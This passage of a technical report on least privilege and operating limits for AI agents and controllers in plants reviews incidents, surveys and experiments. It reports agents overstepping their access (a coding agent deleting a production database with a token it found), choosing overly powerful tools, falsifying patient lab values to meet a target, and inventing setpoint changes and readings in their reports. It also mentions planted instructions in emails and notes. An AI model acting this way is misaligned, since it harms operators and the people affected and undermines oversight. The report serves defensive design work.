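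Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of events from Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion command. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, or even one environment, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token had "more access than the work required" and that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the right choice obvious.

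The agent could use this token without being given it for its task, because it could read the machine's files. Its effective permissions therefore included deleting the production database, even though a list of its direct grants would not have shown this. Restricting the token to the staging environment would have made the command fail, but restricting it to one project might not have helped if staging and production were both in that project.

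Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions also did not cover the agent's command. The delay applied when a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, but a command sent directly by a program took effect at once. A delay would not have prevented the agent's mistake, but it would have let the user undo it. Railway has since applied the delay to both kinds of deletion.

Published accounts disagree about the damage. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS relied partly on a three-month-old backup and permanently lost some recent data, whereas Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a news report that dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although that Friday was April 24. The error is harmless, but it shows how much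 public incident records depend on the press reports they collect.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. However, a list of such incidents can't show how dangerous broad access is. An agent that cannot reach live data cannot delete it, so almost every reported deletion will involve broad access. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many agents have similar access and cause no trouble.

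### The Cruise robotaxi (AI involved)

Accidents with vehicles and conventional control systems are closer to plant operation in that they involve physical processes that nobody can restore from a backup. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the accident from the reports of outside investigators hired by Cruise.

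A car with a human driver hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. It dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h), and might have continued for up to 100 feet if it had not detected that a wheel was slipping. Remote assistance staff connected to the car only after it had started to pull over.

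The car had full control of its steering, brakes and motor, which it needed to drive. The missing limit was a condition on when it could move again after a collision. The car's fallback was to pull over to reach a "minimal risk condition", but with a person under the car, this was far more dangerous than staying still. Koopman argues that the car had recent evidence that another vehicle had hit a pedestrian nearby and that its own tracking had lost her. In his view, it should have needed at least a remote operator's permission before moving.

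The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the root cause, identified no hardware or software failure. The accident may therefore fit Leveson's definition of one in which every part met its requirements. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

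A rule that the car stay still after a collision until someone had checked the scene would have prevented the dragging without changing the model. If the rule had applied to every minor bump, stopped cars would have blocked traffic, and the city had already complained that Cruise's cars caused congestion and got in the way of emergency crews. Limiting the rule to collisions in which the car might have hit a person would have avoided most of these blockages.

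The same rule would not have prevented the first impact. According to the Exponent findings that Koopman cites, the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. It reacted too slowly because of shortcomings in its perception and prediction. The dragging therefore passes the test, but the collision does not clearly pass it.

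### The Boeing 737 MAX (conventional automation)

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control function called MCAS, which followed fixed rules and did not use AI. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first limited each movement to 0.6 degrees but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speed. MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected its last movement.

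On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including the reliance on a single sensor and the lack of guidance on MCAS in the pilots' manuals and training. When the US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required software that compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. The revised MCAS also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

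The two sensors disagreed widely on both flights, so comparing them would have prevented both crashes without stopping MCAS from working. It is harder to say whether the larger movement was excess authority, because Boeing had a reason for it. But an engineer who quadruples what a function may do should also review the checks on its input. An AI system's input checks need the same review when the system moves from advising on a setpoint to writing it.

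### Taum Sauk (conventional control)

The Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water to a hilltop reservoir. Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. Water poured over the wall and washed away part of the embankment, and more than a billion gallons (about four million cubic metres) rushed down the hill. The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent and swept away his family of five, who all survived. The plant's control system did not use AI.

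The controller had permission to run the pumps, which was its whole purpose. It was supposed to stop them when pressure gauges showed that the water had reached the set level, but the gauges had come loose and read too low. Staff had noticed the problem weeks earlier, and the owner had put off the repair. Two backup probes were supposed to stop the pumps if the water rose too far. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff who investigated found that the probes sat higher than the lowest part of the wall, so water could spill over it without reaching the probes.

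The equivalent on the town's four-metre tank would be a cutoff at 4.1 metres. The equipment enforced the limit, but the limit was set too high to prevent an overflow. Probes mounted below the lowest point of the wall would have stopped the pumps in time, so the accident passes the counterfactual test. A survey of the wall would have revealed the mistake. Better software would have made little difference, because an AI controller using the same loose gauges would also have received readings showing that the reservoir was not yet full.

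The controllers in these physical accidents had little or no access that they clearly did not need, unlike the agents in the software cases. Better limits or checks on data would have prevented the accidents, but removing excess permissions would not have. This may well be typical of systems built to control one process, but three accidents chosen for their missing limits are not enough evidence to establish that.

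### Surveys of access and incident rates

Surveys, unlike individual cases, can compare organisations that give AI broad access with those that don't. In a survey by Teleport (2026), a company that sells access-control software, 76% of organisations whose AI systems had more privileges than they needed reported an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to what each task required. Teleport's headline claim that over-privileged AI has 4.5 times the incident rate comes from these two figures.

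Teleport commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025, at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* adds that they were in the United States. "Infrastructure" here means computing infrastructure, and the survey's definition covers uses such as chat tools for engineers, compliance automation and incident detection. The results do not directly cover power stations or waterworks.

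The overall incident rate of 59% includes suspected incidents. In *2026 Research*, Teleport's own summary, Pitts (2026) reports that 35% of respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one but could not confirm it. Some organisations evidently can't tell whether AI caused a problem, which is another reason to distrust public incident counts.

The comparison group was probably small. If every organisation belonged to one of the two access groups, an overall incident rate of 59% implies that about 29% of them, or roughly 60, had limited access. About ten of those would have reported an incident. With numbers that small, the true ratio between the two groups' incident rates could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 8, even if the sample was representative, though the difference is still too large to be explained by chance alone.

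However, it could have causes other than access. Pitts reports that organisations confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Organisations that relied heavily on static credentials, such as passwords and long-lived tokens, had a rate of 67%, compared with 47% for those that relied on them less. Confidence itself is unlikely to cause incidents. Pitts suggests that confident organisations have deployed more complex agents, and the same explanation could apply to those that grant broad access. An organisation with 50 agents has more opportunities for an incident than one with a single chatbot, and probably more unneeded permissions too.

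Confidence can't explain the whole gap. If only confidence mattered, the rate in each access group would be a mixture of 72% and 33%, and so would lie between them. The actual rates, 76% and 17%, are both outside that range. The same reasoning rules out static credentials as the only explanation. A stronger influence that the survey didn't measure, such as how much work the agents do, could still explain the gap.

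Hindsight may also have widened the gap, because a company's incident history could affect how its security leader answered the question about access. A leader whose company has just had an incident is more likely to look at the AI system's permissions and decide they were too broad. A leader at a company without incidents may never have checked and may assume that access is limited.

Teleport nevertheless presents the result as causal. Its chief executive, Ev Kontsevoy, concludes in the press release, "It's not the AI that's unsafe. It's the access we're giving it." The company sells a remedy for excessive access, so it benefits if customers believe this. A better test would narrow access at randomly chosen organisations and compare their later incidents with those at the others. Even comparing the same organisations before and after such a change would be more informative than a single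 round of interviews.

The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025) summarises a survey report by SailPoint, which sells access-management software. The survey found that 80% of companies using AI agents had seen unexpected behaviour, including unauthorised access to systems. This suggests that such behaviour is common, but without a comparison between broad and narrow access, the figure can't show what caused it.

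## Experiments with AI controllers and agents

In an experiment, unlike a survey, a researcher can change one limit or permission and repeat the task with the same model. Experiments on limits mostly use simulated buildings and power grids, while experiments on permissions mostly use simulated office and software work.

### Limits that are missing or too cheap to break

Many experimental controllers learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The controller acts on a simulated plant, gets a score called the reward after each step, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Its designer can leave an operating limit out of the reward, subtract a penalty when the controller breaks it, or add a mechanism that replaces forbidden actions.

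Agents trained without constraints overloaded transmission lines in *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on simulated power grids. A single score can hide such failures. In one task in Pan, Liu and colleagues' *PowerZooJax* (2026), an agent adjusts six flexible loads on a small distribution network and earns reward only for reducing energy losses. The benchmark counts voltage violations separately, so a large saving can't offset them.

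A penalty that is too low can be as bad as none. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained heat pump controllers for a simulated house in Brussels to minimise electricity use plus a penalty for every degree outside a comfort range. They trained each of two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, five times at each of 12 penalty weights from 0.02 to 2.

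At the lowest penalty weights, the best policy was not to heat the house at all. Violations totalled 2,390 degree-hours in a 14-day test, so the house was on average about 7°C outside its limits. At a weight of 2, the same algorithms reduced violations to 13 or 14 degree-hours. The house's ordinary controller, which received no forecasts, had 59 degree-hours of violations and used more electricity. The unheated house resembles the energy-saving pump described earlier, except that here the reward included the limits but penalised breaking them too lightly.

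In optimisation theory, the penalty for breaking a limit must exceed the limit's shadow price if a controller that plans ahead with a model of the building is to comply. The shadow price is the extra cost of reducing the violation by one more unit. If the penalty is smaller, the controller has a lower total cost when it breaks the limit than when it complies.

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) estimated this trade-off in the Smart Buildings Challenge, a contest in which one controller has to run the heating and ventilation of buildings it has never encountered. The contest weights lost comfort at 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.2 each. The researchers changed only how the planning controller treated the comfort range. The table shows the weighted losses per step, in thousandths; lower is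 better.

| Treatment of the comfort range | Comfort loss, 30 training scenarios | Energy and carbon, 30 training scenarios | Comfort loss, 48 new buildings | Energy and carbon, 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Penalty weight 100,000 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Penalty weight 10,000 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| Penalty weight 3,000 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
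| Penalty weight 1,000 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

When the weight fell from 10,000 to 3,000 in the training scenarios, weighted comfort loss rose by 0.88. Dividing by 0.6 gives an unweighted rise of 1.47. Energy and carbon fell by only 0.22, so the shadow price was about

0.22 / 1.47 = 0.15

The contest's comfort weight of 0.6 is about four times as high, so giving up comfort to save energy made the score worse.

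The middle rows matter most for a plant owner. With a weight of 3,000, comfort loss was about six times as high as with the hard limit in the training scenarios, which might seem a reasonable compromise, but about 76 times as high in the new buildings. Meeting the limit costs more in some buildings and climates than in others, so a penalty that works at one site may be too low at the next. A penalty could also become too low at the same site over time. If electricity prices doubled, for example, a penalty that had kept the town's water tank above its minimum level might no longer do so, whereas a hard limit doesn't depend on the price.

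A hard limit isn't always better than a penalty. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with comfort weighted well below 0.15, a suitable penalty beat the hard limit by up to 28%. It is reasonable to accept a little discomfort to save energy, but few owners would let a tank overflow for the same reason.

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) warns that very high penalties can make an agent that controls grid voltage overly conservative. In the heat-pump experiment, for example, when Liebeskind and colleagues raised the penalty weight for SAC from 2 to 100, violations fell from 13 to 4 degree-hours, but electricity use rose by 47%.

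### Penalties that a controller fails to learn from

A learning controller may break a limit even when the penalty is high enough in theory. Chen and colleagues also trained controllers with the common algorithm PPO for up to 3 million steps, with two long runs for each way of handling the limit. The contest's fixed penalty was four times the shadow price, but the controller trained with it never learned to keep rooms within the comfort range. The team suspects the signal was too weak because all the rooms in a building shared a single reward.

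Two other methods worked better. One, a Lagrangian method, raised the penalty during training for as long as violations stayed above a threshold. By the end, its comfort loss was about a thirteenth of the loss with the fixed penalty. The other replaced each proposed action with the nearest one that a model predicted would keep the room in range. Its comfort loss was very low from the first evaluation onward.

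However, after about 1.3 million steps, the controller whose actions were replaced began to waste energy, and it finished with the worst overall score of the three. The cause is unknown, but the algorithm may have learned from the actions it proposed rather than the ones the building received. If so, an owner who limits a controller that is still learning should monitor its performance as well as its violations.

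A controller can break a limit even when the limit is called "hard". In the heat-pump experiment, all the hard-limit versions broke the comfort range, by 4.3 degree-hours for a planning controller and by 7.5 and 12.7 for two Lagrangian ones. Some of this was unavoidable, because a test could start outside the range and the house had no cooling. But the Lagrangian versions also used a weaker constraint, which limited the expected total of violations rather than violations at each step.

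*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes limits that must hold on average from limits that must hold at every step, and says that process plants typically need the second kind, both during training and in use. A controller that keeps a tank's average level at three metres could still let the tank overflow once a month.

Researchers have known for years that reinforcement learning methods designed to respect safety limits don't do so reliably. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety limits. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), its developers concluded that the constrained methods of the time needed to be stronger or better tuned. Newer methods do better but still break limits often while they learn. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement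 Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), a standard Lagrangian method violated the constraint about 90% of the time during training on one simulated driving task, and an improved version did so about 50% of the time. *SteinGate* (2026) also reports that Lagrangian methods kept exceeding the limit. These tasks involve simulated robots and vehicles, so the percentages don't apply to industrial plants, but the results are a strong reason not to let a controller learn by trial and error on live equipment.

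A mechanism that corrects unsafe actions also helped in a simulation of grid voltage. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), one of two methods that relied only on penalties never fully eliminated small spikes of voltage violations. Agents with a safety layer avoided the penalties because the layer corrected their actions first. But the layer could only be as good as its predictions, and the same is true of the replaced actions in the building experiment.

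### Language-model agents on a test plant

A language model that runs equipment usually gets its goal and limits as text, or has to discover the limits by trial and error. *Narrow and Deep* tested the second case on a real air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the humidity of the air leaving the chamber, measured as its dew point, into a target band. In the other six, it had to raise the chamber's temperature. The agents, running on GLM-5.2 and gpt-5.6-sol, reached the band in 12 of the 14 runs.

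The safety software refused 25 commands, 15 of which named a setpoint that the run did not allow. The researchers had told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could change or by how much, so the agents were not disobeying instructions. The refusals show that an agent without stated limits will try whatever settings it associates with the goal. The experiment had no comparison group that knew the limits in advance, so it doesn't show how many refusals a clearer instruction would have prevented.

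The agents' reports were less reliable than their control. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with invented readings that appeared to confirm the new value. It noticed twice that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant.

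Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the data it had just received. For gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. In two of GLM-5.2's runs, the researchers put current readings in every prompt and asked again when the agent answered without using a tool. The share of unsupported claims in those runs was 31% to 38%, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs, although the two runs were also shorter. An operator who relied on such an agent's messages would sometimes be misinformed about the plant, even if the agent had only the permissions it needed.

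A separate part of the study varied what agents knew about the plant. It gave four models with publicly available weights nine tasks from the plant's records, such as diagnosing a past fault, and measured how often they avoided the most tempting mistake. With only raw controller addresses and numbers, they avoided it about 6% of the time. Names and units raised that to 60.5%, and a written description of the plant raised it to 80.2%. The description helped most in tasks whose answers it contained, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar faults. The findings still suggest that owners can cheaply prevent many errors by labelling their data properly.

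One plant and 14 runs are a small sample for estimating general rates, and comparable figures are scarce. *From Detection to Action* (2026) notes that studies of language models in process plants rarely check proposed actions explicitly against interlocks and operating envelopes. Townsend reports that in Booz Allen's laboratory test, AI agents also moved physical equipment on industrial systems they had not seen before.

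### Agents that choose needlessly powerful tools

How often agents choose needlessly powerful tools depends on the type of task as well as the model. Yang and colleagues found some of the highest rates in work on computing infrastructure, where DeepSeek-v3.2 used such a tool in 46.4% of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 14.3% of infrastructure cases, compared with 3.1% in healthcare.

The team suggests that troubleshooting makes powerful actions look legitimate, while training has made models more cautious in regulated fields. In a plant, repairing a failed connection to a controller is much like repairing a failed server, but a model might also have learned to be careful in such settings. The experiment doesn't show which effect would matter more.

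Qwen3.5-397B used tools that bypassed a safety step in 45.7% of the cases designed to offer such a tool, but used tools with a wider scope than needed in 13.1% of the cases designed around scope. An owner who checks only how many devices an agent can reach might therefore overlook the kind of tool the model misused more often, such as one that writes a setpoint without the usual check.

*FORTIS* (2026) describes two ways models justify choosing tools with broader access than a task needs under ordinary conditions. When a request covers several targets, a model may pick one broad tool instead of using a narrow tool several times. A model may also use a stronger tool because the narrow one lacks an optional feature. In a plant, an agent told to adjust three pumps might use a tool that can write to the whole pumping station.

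Telling agents how powerful each tool is makes them somewhat less likely to choose tools with more privilege than they need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on the same 544 scenarios under five conditions. Labels showing each tool's privilege reduced needlessly powerful choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate. Irrelevant labels in the same format did not, so the reduction came from the content of the labels.

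On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the agent had tried the standard ones. The experiment also left the agents' permissions unchanged, so it measured how well information restrains an agent with broad access but did not test the effect of removing that access.

### Agents under pressure to hit a target

Plant owners often judge systems by numbers such as downtime or energy per tonne, and a target can lead an agent to break a rule it has been given. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* with 40 simulated jobs, each of which gives the agent a role, rules to respect, files and tools, and a performance target. They have since updated the benchmark with newer models.

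In one task, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database holds 55 patients, but 25 of them have a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the cutoff of 10. The model Minimax-M2.7 called these results probable data entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote all 25 with lower values.

Twelve models attempted each job twice, once with an explicit demand to reach the target and once with the target described only as desirable. Four AI models scored the attempts, but none scored its own. They judged that agents had intentionally broken a rule in 298 of 950 valid runs, or 31%. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in none of its 80 runs and Grok 4.20 in 62.8% of its runs. Most models did so in at least 25%.

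The explicit demand made only a small difference. Among the pairs in which both runs were valid, agents broke rules in about 34% of runs with the demand and 29% of runs without it, so softer wording is unlikely to solve the problem. The setting mattered far more. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when they checked experimental results for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when they did a very similar job for a grant renewal. A good result on one task in a plant may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will behave on another.

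The models rarely broke rules out of ignorance. When Li and colleagues asked them to judge their own rule-breaking runs, seven of the 11 models concerned classed at least 82% of those runs as unethical. Adding another written rule may not help much in such cases. Removing the recruitment agent's write access to patient records would have stopped this falsification while still letting the agent send its invitations. But the benchmark didn't vary access, so it can't show whether the agent would have found another way to reach 50.

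These rates do not predict how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately built loopholes into some of the jobs, such as a check that looks only for the existence of a safety log. People did not verify the AI judges' scores, and only five of the 40 jobs concern logistics, supply chains or industry. The agents changed files rather than operating equipment such as valves, so the results apply most directly to agents that write inspection records, calibrate alarms or report test results, where a false entry could hide a real hazard.

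Newer models aren't reliably better. In the same benchmark, the rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The rate fell in five of the nine model families, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

OpenAI found a similar problem in its own tests. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Safety head Saachi Jain named two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

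The same two weaknesses appeared on the air-handling plant, where agents tried setpoints outside the allowed list and reported changes they had not made. The model in OpenAI's case never reached customers, so the case is evidence that testing can catch such a problem before release. An owner who replaces the model behind an agent should likewise repeat the plant's own tests.

### Sensor faults, rare states and operators

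Simulated controllers often get better information than real ones. Liebeskind and colleagues gave their controllers exact weather forecasts, and fitted the planning controller's model to the same simulation it later controlled. On the air-handling plant, by contrast, a dew-point sensor in the chamber reads too high, and the relative-humidity sensors are unreliable in the very dry range where the plant mostly runs. A humidity reading stuck at 0% once triggered a series of equipment stops. A controller that always stays within its limits in simulation may exceed them in a real plant without the data showing it.

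Long training doesn't ensure that a controller has been trained on rare conditions. In the building experiment, training lasted 3 million five-minute steps, equivalent to more than 28 years of operation. But Chen and colleagues drew all of these steps from six 30-day scenarios, so the training repeated the same six months of conditions. It would include a once-in-a-decade heatwave only if one of those scenarios contained it.

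A simulator also contains only the physics its developers know about. A simulator of the Moerdijk plant would probably have left out the reaction behind the explosion, and an AI controller could have passed thousands of simulated start-ups without encountering it.

Operators are missing from almost all of these experiments. Even on the real air-handling plant, no person changed a setting during any of the 14 runs. Their absence could bias the results in either direction. An alert operator might have caught many of the errors, which would make the experiments too pessimistic. But an operator might also have believed the agent that reported five setpoint changes and spent three hours looking for a fault in healthy equipment.

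Researchers can fill some of these gaps by adding stuck and drifting sensors to a simulation, or by replaying real incidents from a plant's records, as *Narrow and Deep* did for its diagnosis tasks. Replays can't show how the plant would have responded to a different action. To learn how operators respond, researchers have to include them in the experiment, with their usual workload and without telling them when the agent will be wrong.

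## Least privilege in an industrial plant

Some of the agents in these experiments used powerful tools that their tasks didn't need. The most direct remedy is not to give them such tools, which is an application of the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), stated the principle as a rule for designing secure computers: every program and user should have the fewest privileges the job requires. Security guides now usually add that the privileges should end when the job does.

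### Why fixed roles suit agents badly

A conventional controller is easy to restrict. A program that fills a town's water tank reads one level sensor and drives one valve, and may do nothing else for 15 years. An AI agent's tasks vary, and it chooses its steps as it works, so nobody knows at the start which permissions it will need.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in one of her emails. At first the assistant only needs to find that email. The list asks for a summary of her recent mail, posted to her Slack account, so the assistant now needs to read mail and post messages. No one can restrict its posts to her account until it has looked up the account name. A role that covered every such request would let the assistant send anything to anyone, while a role written for one request would block the next.

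Plants have the same problem, but perhaps in a milder form. An agent investigating why a pump keeps stopping might need vibration data, the maintenance history or the motor drive settings, depending on what it finds. Most of that uncertainty is about what the agent has to read, and the owner can usually decide in advance what the agent may change.

### Granting rights in order

The owner starts by listing the actions the task needs. The maintenance assistant that borrowed an engineer's account, for example, has to read 200 data tags and write work orders. Engineers who know the job should check this list even if a language model drafts it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models inferred the permissions for a task, leaving out some it needed and granting sensitive ones it didn't. Telling such a model to be more cautious might remove some of the unneeded permissions,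 but the model would probably also leave out more of the ones the task needs.

The assistant then needs its own identity. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes the entity to which a system grants rights as "the unit of accountability". If the assistant logs in as the engineer, the log can't show which of them changed a setpoint, and the owner can't withdraw the assistant's rights without locking out the engineer. In their May 2026 guide, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that every agent have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry. Staff regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and the system refuses any unlisted agent.

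Next, the owner separates reading from writing by giving the assistant one credential that can read plant data and another that works only in the work-order system.

Each credential should then allow only named tags and commands. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends setting read and write permissions for individual data points inside PLCs. The assistant's list would contain its 200 tags and one command, "create work order". If an engineer later adds a tag to a PLC, the assistant can't read it until someone puts it on the list.

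A list of permitted tools may still give an agent too much access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also restricting the values an agent may enter when it uses a tool, the amount of data it gets back and the rights it can pass to a helper agent. For instance, the maintenance assistant could create a work order for any machine it monitors, but could not mark the order as approved or buy parts.

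The system should check the agent's permissions at each request instead of relying on a result stored at start-up. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that a central service decide on each request. If an engineer withdraws a permission at 10:00, a request that depends on it will then fail at 10:01. However, the AI stops working whenever the central service does. Such an outage is an inconvenience for a maintenance assistant, but an AI that adjusts setpoints needs a fallback.

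Rights should also expire. The agencies want short-lived credentials that end with the job, in place of passwords and tokens that last for years. If the assistant needs to adjust alarm limits during only one week of the year, a right that lapses after that week exists for about 2% of the year. Expiry also helps with credentials that people forget about. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database had found a token on the user's machine, which it could not have used if the token had expired.

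The owner should log every action, including refused requests. A refused request shows that either the list of permitted actions lacks something or the agent is straying from its task. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

Finally, the AI must not be able to change its own rights, or it could undo the earlier steps. ASD's ACSC and its partners would forbid such changes outright, and would let an agent delegate work without specific approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and leaves a record of who granted what. An agent that can create accounts, or edit the file that lists its permitted tags, can give itself new rights indirectly. That file therefore has to be on a system the agent can't write to.

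### Orchestrator, reader and actuator

When a task needs broad read access and some write access, the owner can divide it among several agents. The May 2026 guide suggests roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them and delegations that expire. It doesn't define these roles, but their names suggest that one agent plans the work, another collects information and another carries out changes.

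Suppose a waterworks uses this split for its tank. The reader reads demand forecasts, weather reports and maintenance notes, but can't write to anything. The actuator can write the level setpoint, but receives only a number and a time. The orchestrator passes requests between them and has no access to the plant. If someone has planted an instruction in a maintenance note, the agent that reads it doesn't have permission to act on it.

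The split achieves little if the actuator carries out every request from the orchestrator, because misleading input to the reader could then pass through the orchestrator and change the setpoint. The actuator, or preferably a simple program in front of it, has to check each request against its own list of permitted actions.

Dividing permissions among agents can also make it harder to see what the agents can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions held by different agents in a company may combine across departments and security domains. Its analysis takes place at the design stage, before any agent runs, and shows which combinations need an approval step or narrower permissions. An owner can do this on paper for three agents but will probably need software for 50.

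### Sending data out of the plant

Account settings that were correct at first can become wrong over the years, so the network should provide a separate barrier. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, such as the controllers of one production line. A conduit is a set of communication channels between zones, and the owner decides what may pass through it. If the only conduit between the assistant's server and the PLCs allows nothing but readings from the PLCs, the assistant can't load new control logic, whatever account it uses.

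CISA wrote its April 2026 guide with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, and aligned it with these standards. Under zero trust, a user or device doesn't get access just because it is already on the network. The system checks identity, context and risk for each access, and its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. The agencies warn that applying the office version of zero trust wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible", because plants have old equipment and can't tolerate interruptions. They recommend dividing the plant into segments separated by firewalls, controlled gateways, jump hosts (hardened computers that every remote session must pass through) and data diodes (hardware that lets data travel in only one direction).

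CISA and its partners had already recommended in December 2025 that plants push data out to AI systems, so that the AI never has standing access to the OT network. For the maintenance assistant, a server inside the plant could copy the 200 tags once a minute and send them through a data diode to a database on the business network. The assistant reads that database and writes its work orders on the business network too, so it never connects to the plant.

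A diode is more reliable than a read-only account, because no mistake in its settings can make it carry commands in the other direction. But it blocks commands only on the connection where it is installed. CISA and its co-authors note that people can bridge even a complete gap between networks. For example, an engineer bypasses the diode by connecting a laptop running an AI tool to a PLC.

The December guide warns that sending data out also carries a risk, because attackers could use a central store of plant data to plan more precise damage. The agencies suggest exporting only the features or summaries the AI needs, which applies least privilege to data as well as to commands.

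A diode also rules out an AI whose job is to change setpoints. Instead of using a diode, the plant could have the AI write its proposed value to a buffer outside the plant. A small program inside the plant would collect the value, check that it was for a permitted tag and pass it on. This lets information in, but only one number for one tag, and the AI has no connection it could use for anything else.

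Identity systems need the same separation. Joint guidance from CISA and others advises against directly connecting the systems that manage office and plant accounts. An agent with a company login then has no account on the control network unless someone deliberately creates one.

With these steps in place, the maintenance assistant keeps everything it needs and loses the rest.

| Right | Before | After | What enforces the new limit |
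|---|---|---|---|
| Read data tags | 200, inside the plant | 200, from a copy outside it | One-way transfer |
| Create work orders | Yes | Yes, for monitored machines only | Work-order system |
| Change setpoints | 120 | 0 | No plant account and no inbound path |
| Load new logic | 3 PLCs | 0 | No plant account and no inbound path |

The number of excess actions falls from 123 to zero. This is an easy case, because the assistant never needed to write to the plant. An AI that controls the tank level would keep write access to at least one setpoint, and the owner would have to rely more on the software that checks its requests.

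### Tests of tools that restrict agents

Progent is a program that checks every call an agent makes to its tools. Each rule in its policy names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call, such as the recipient of a message. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent so that it can continue with the rest of the task.

To avoid the problem of fixed roles, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. That model could itself fall for planted instructions. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed rules, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent automatically changes P to P′ only if

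A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, if the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's rights can only shrink unless someone agrees to extend them. Suppose one of the emails in the earlier example contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if the policy model proposes to allow this, the proposal goes to the approver and doesn't take effect by itself.

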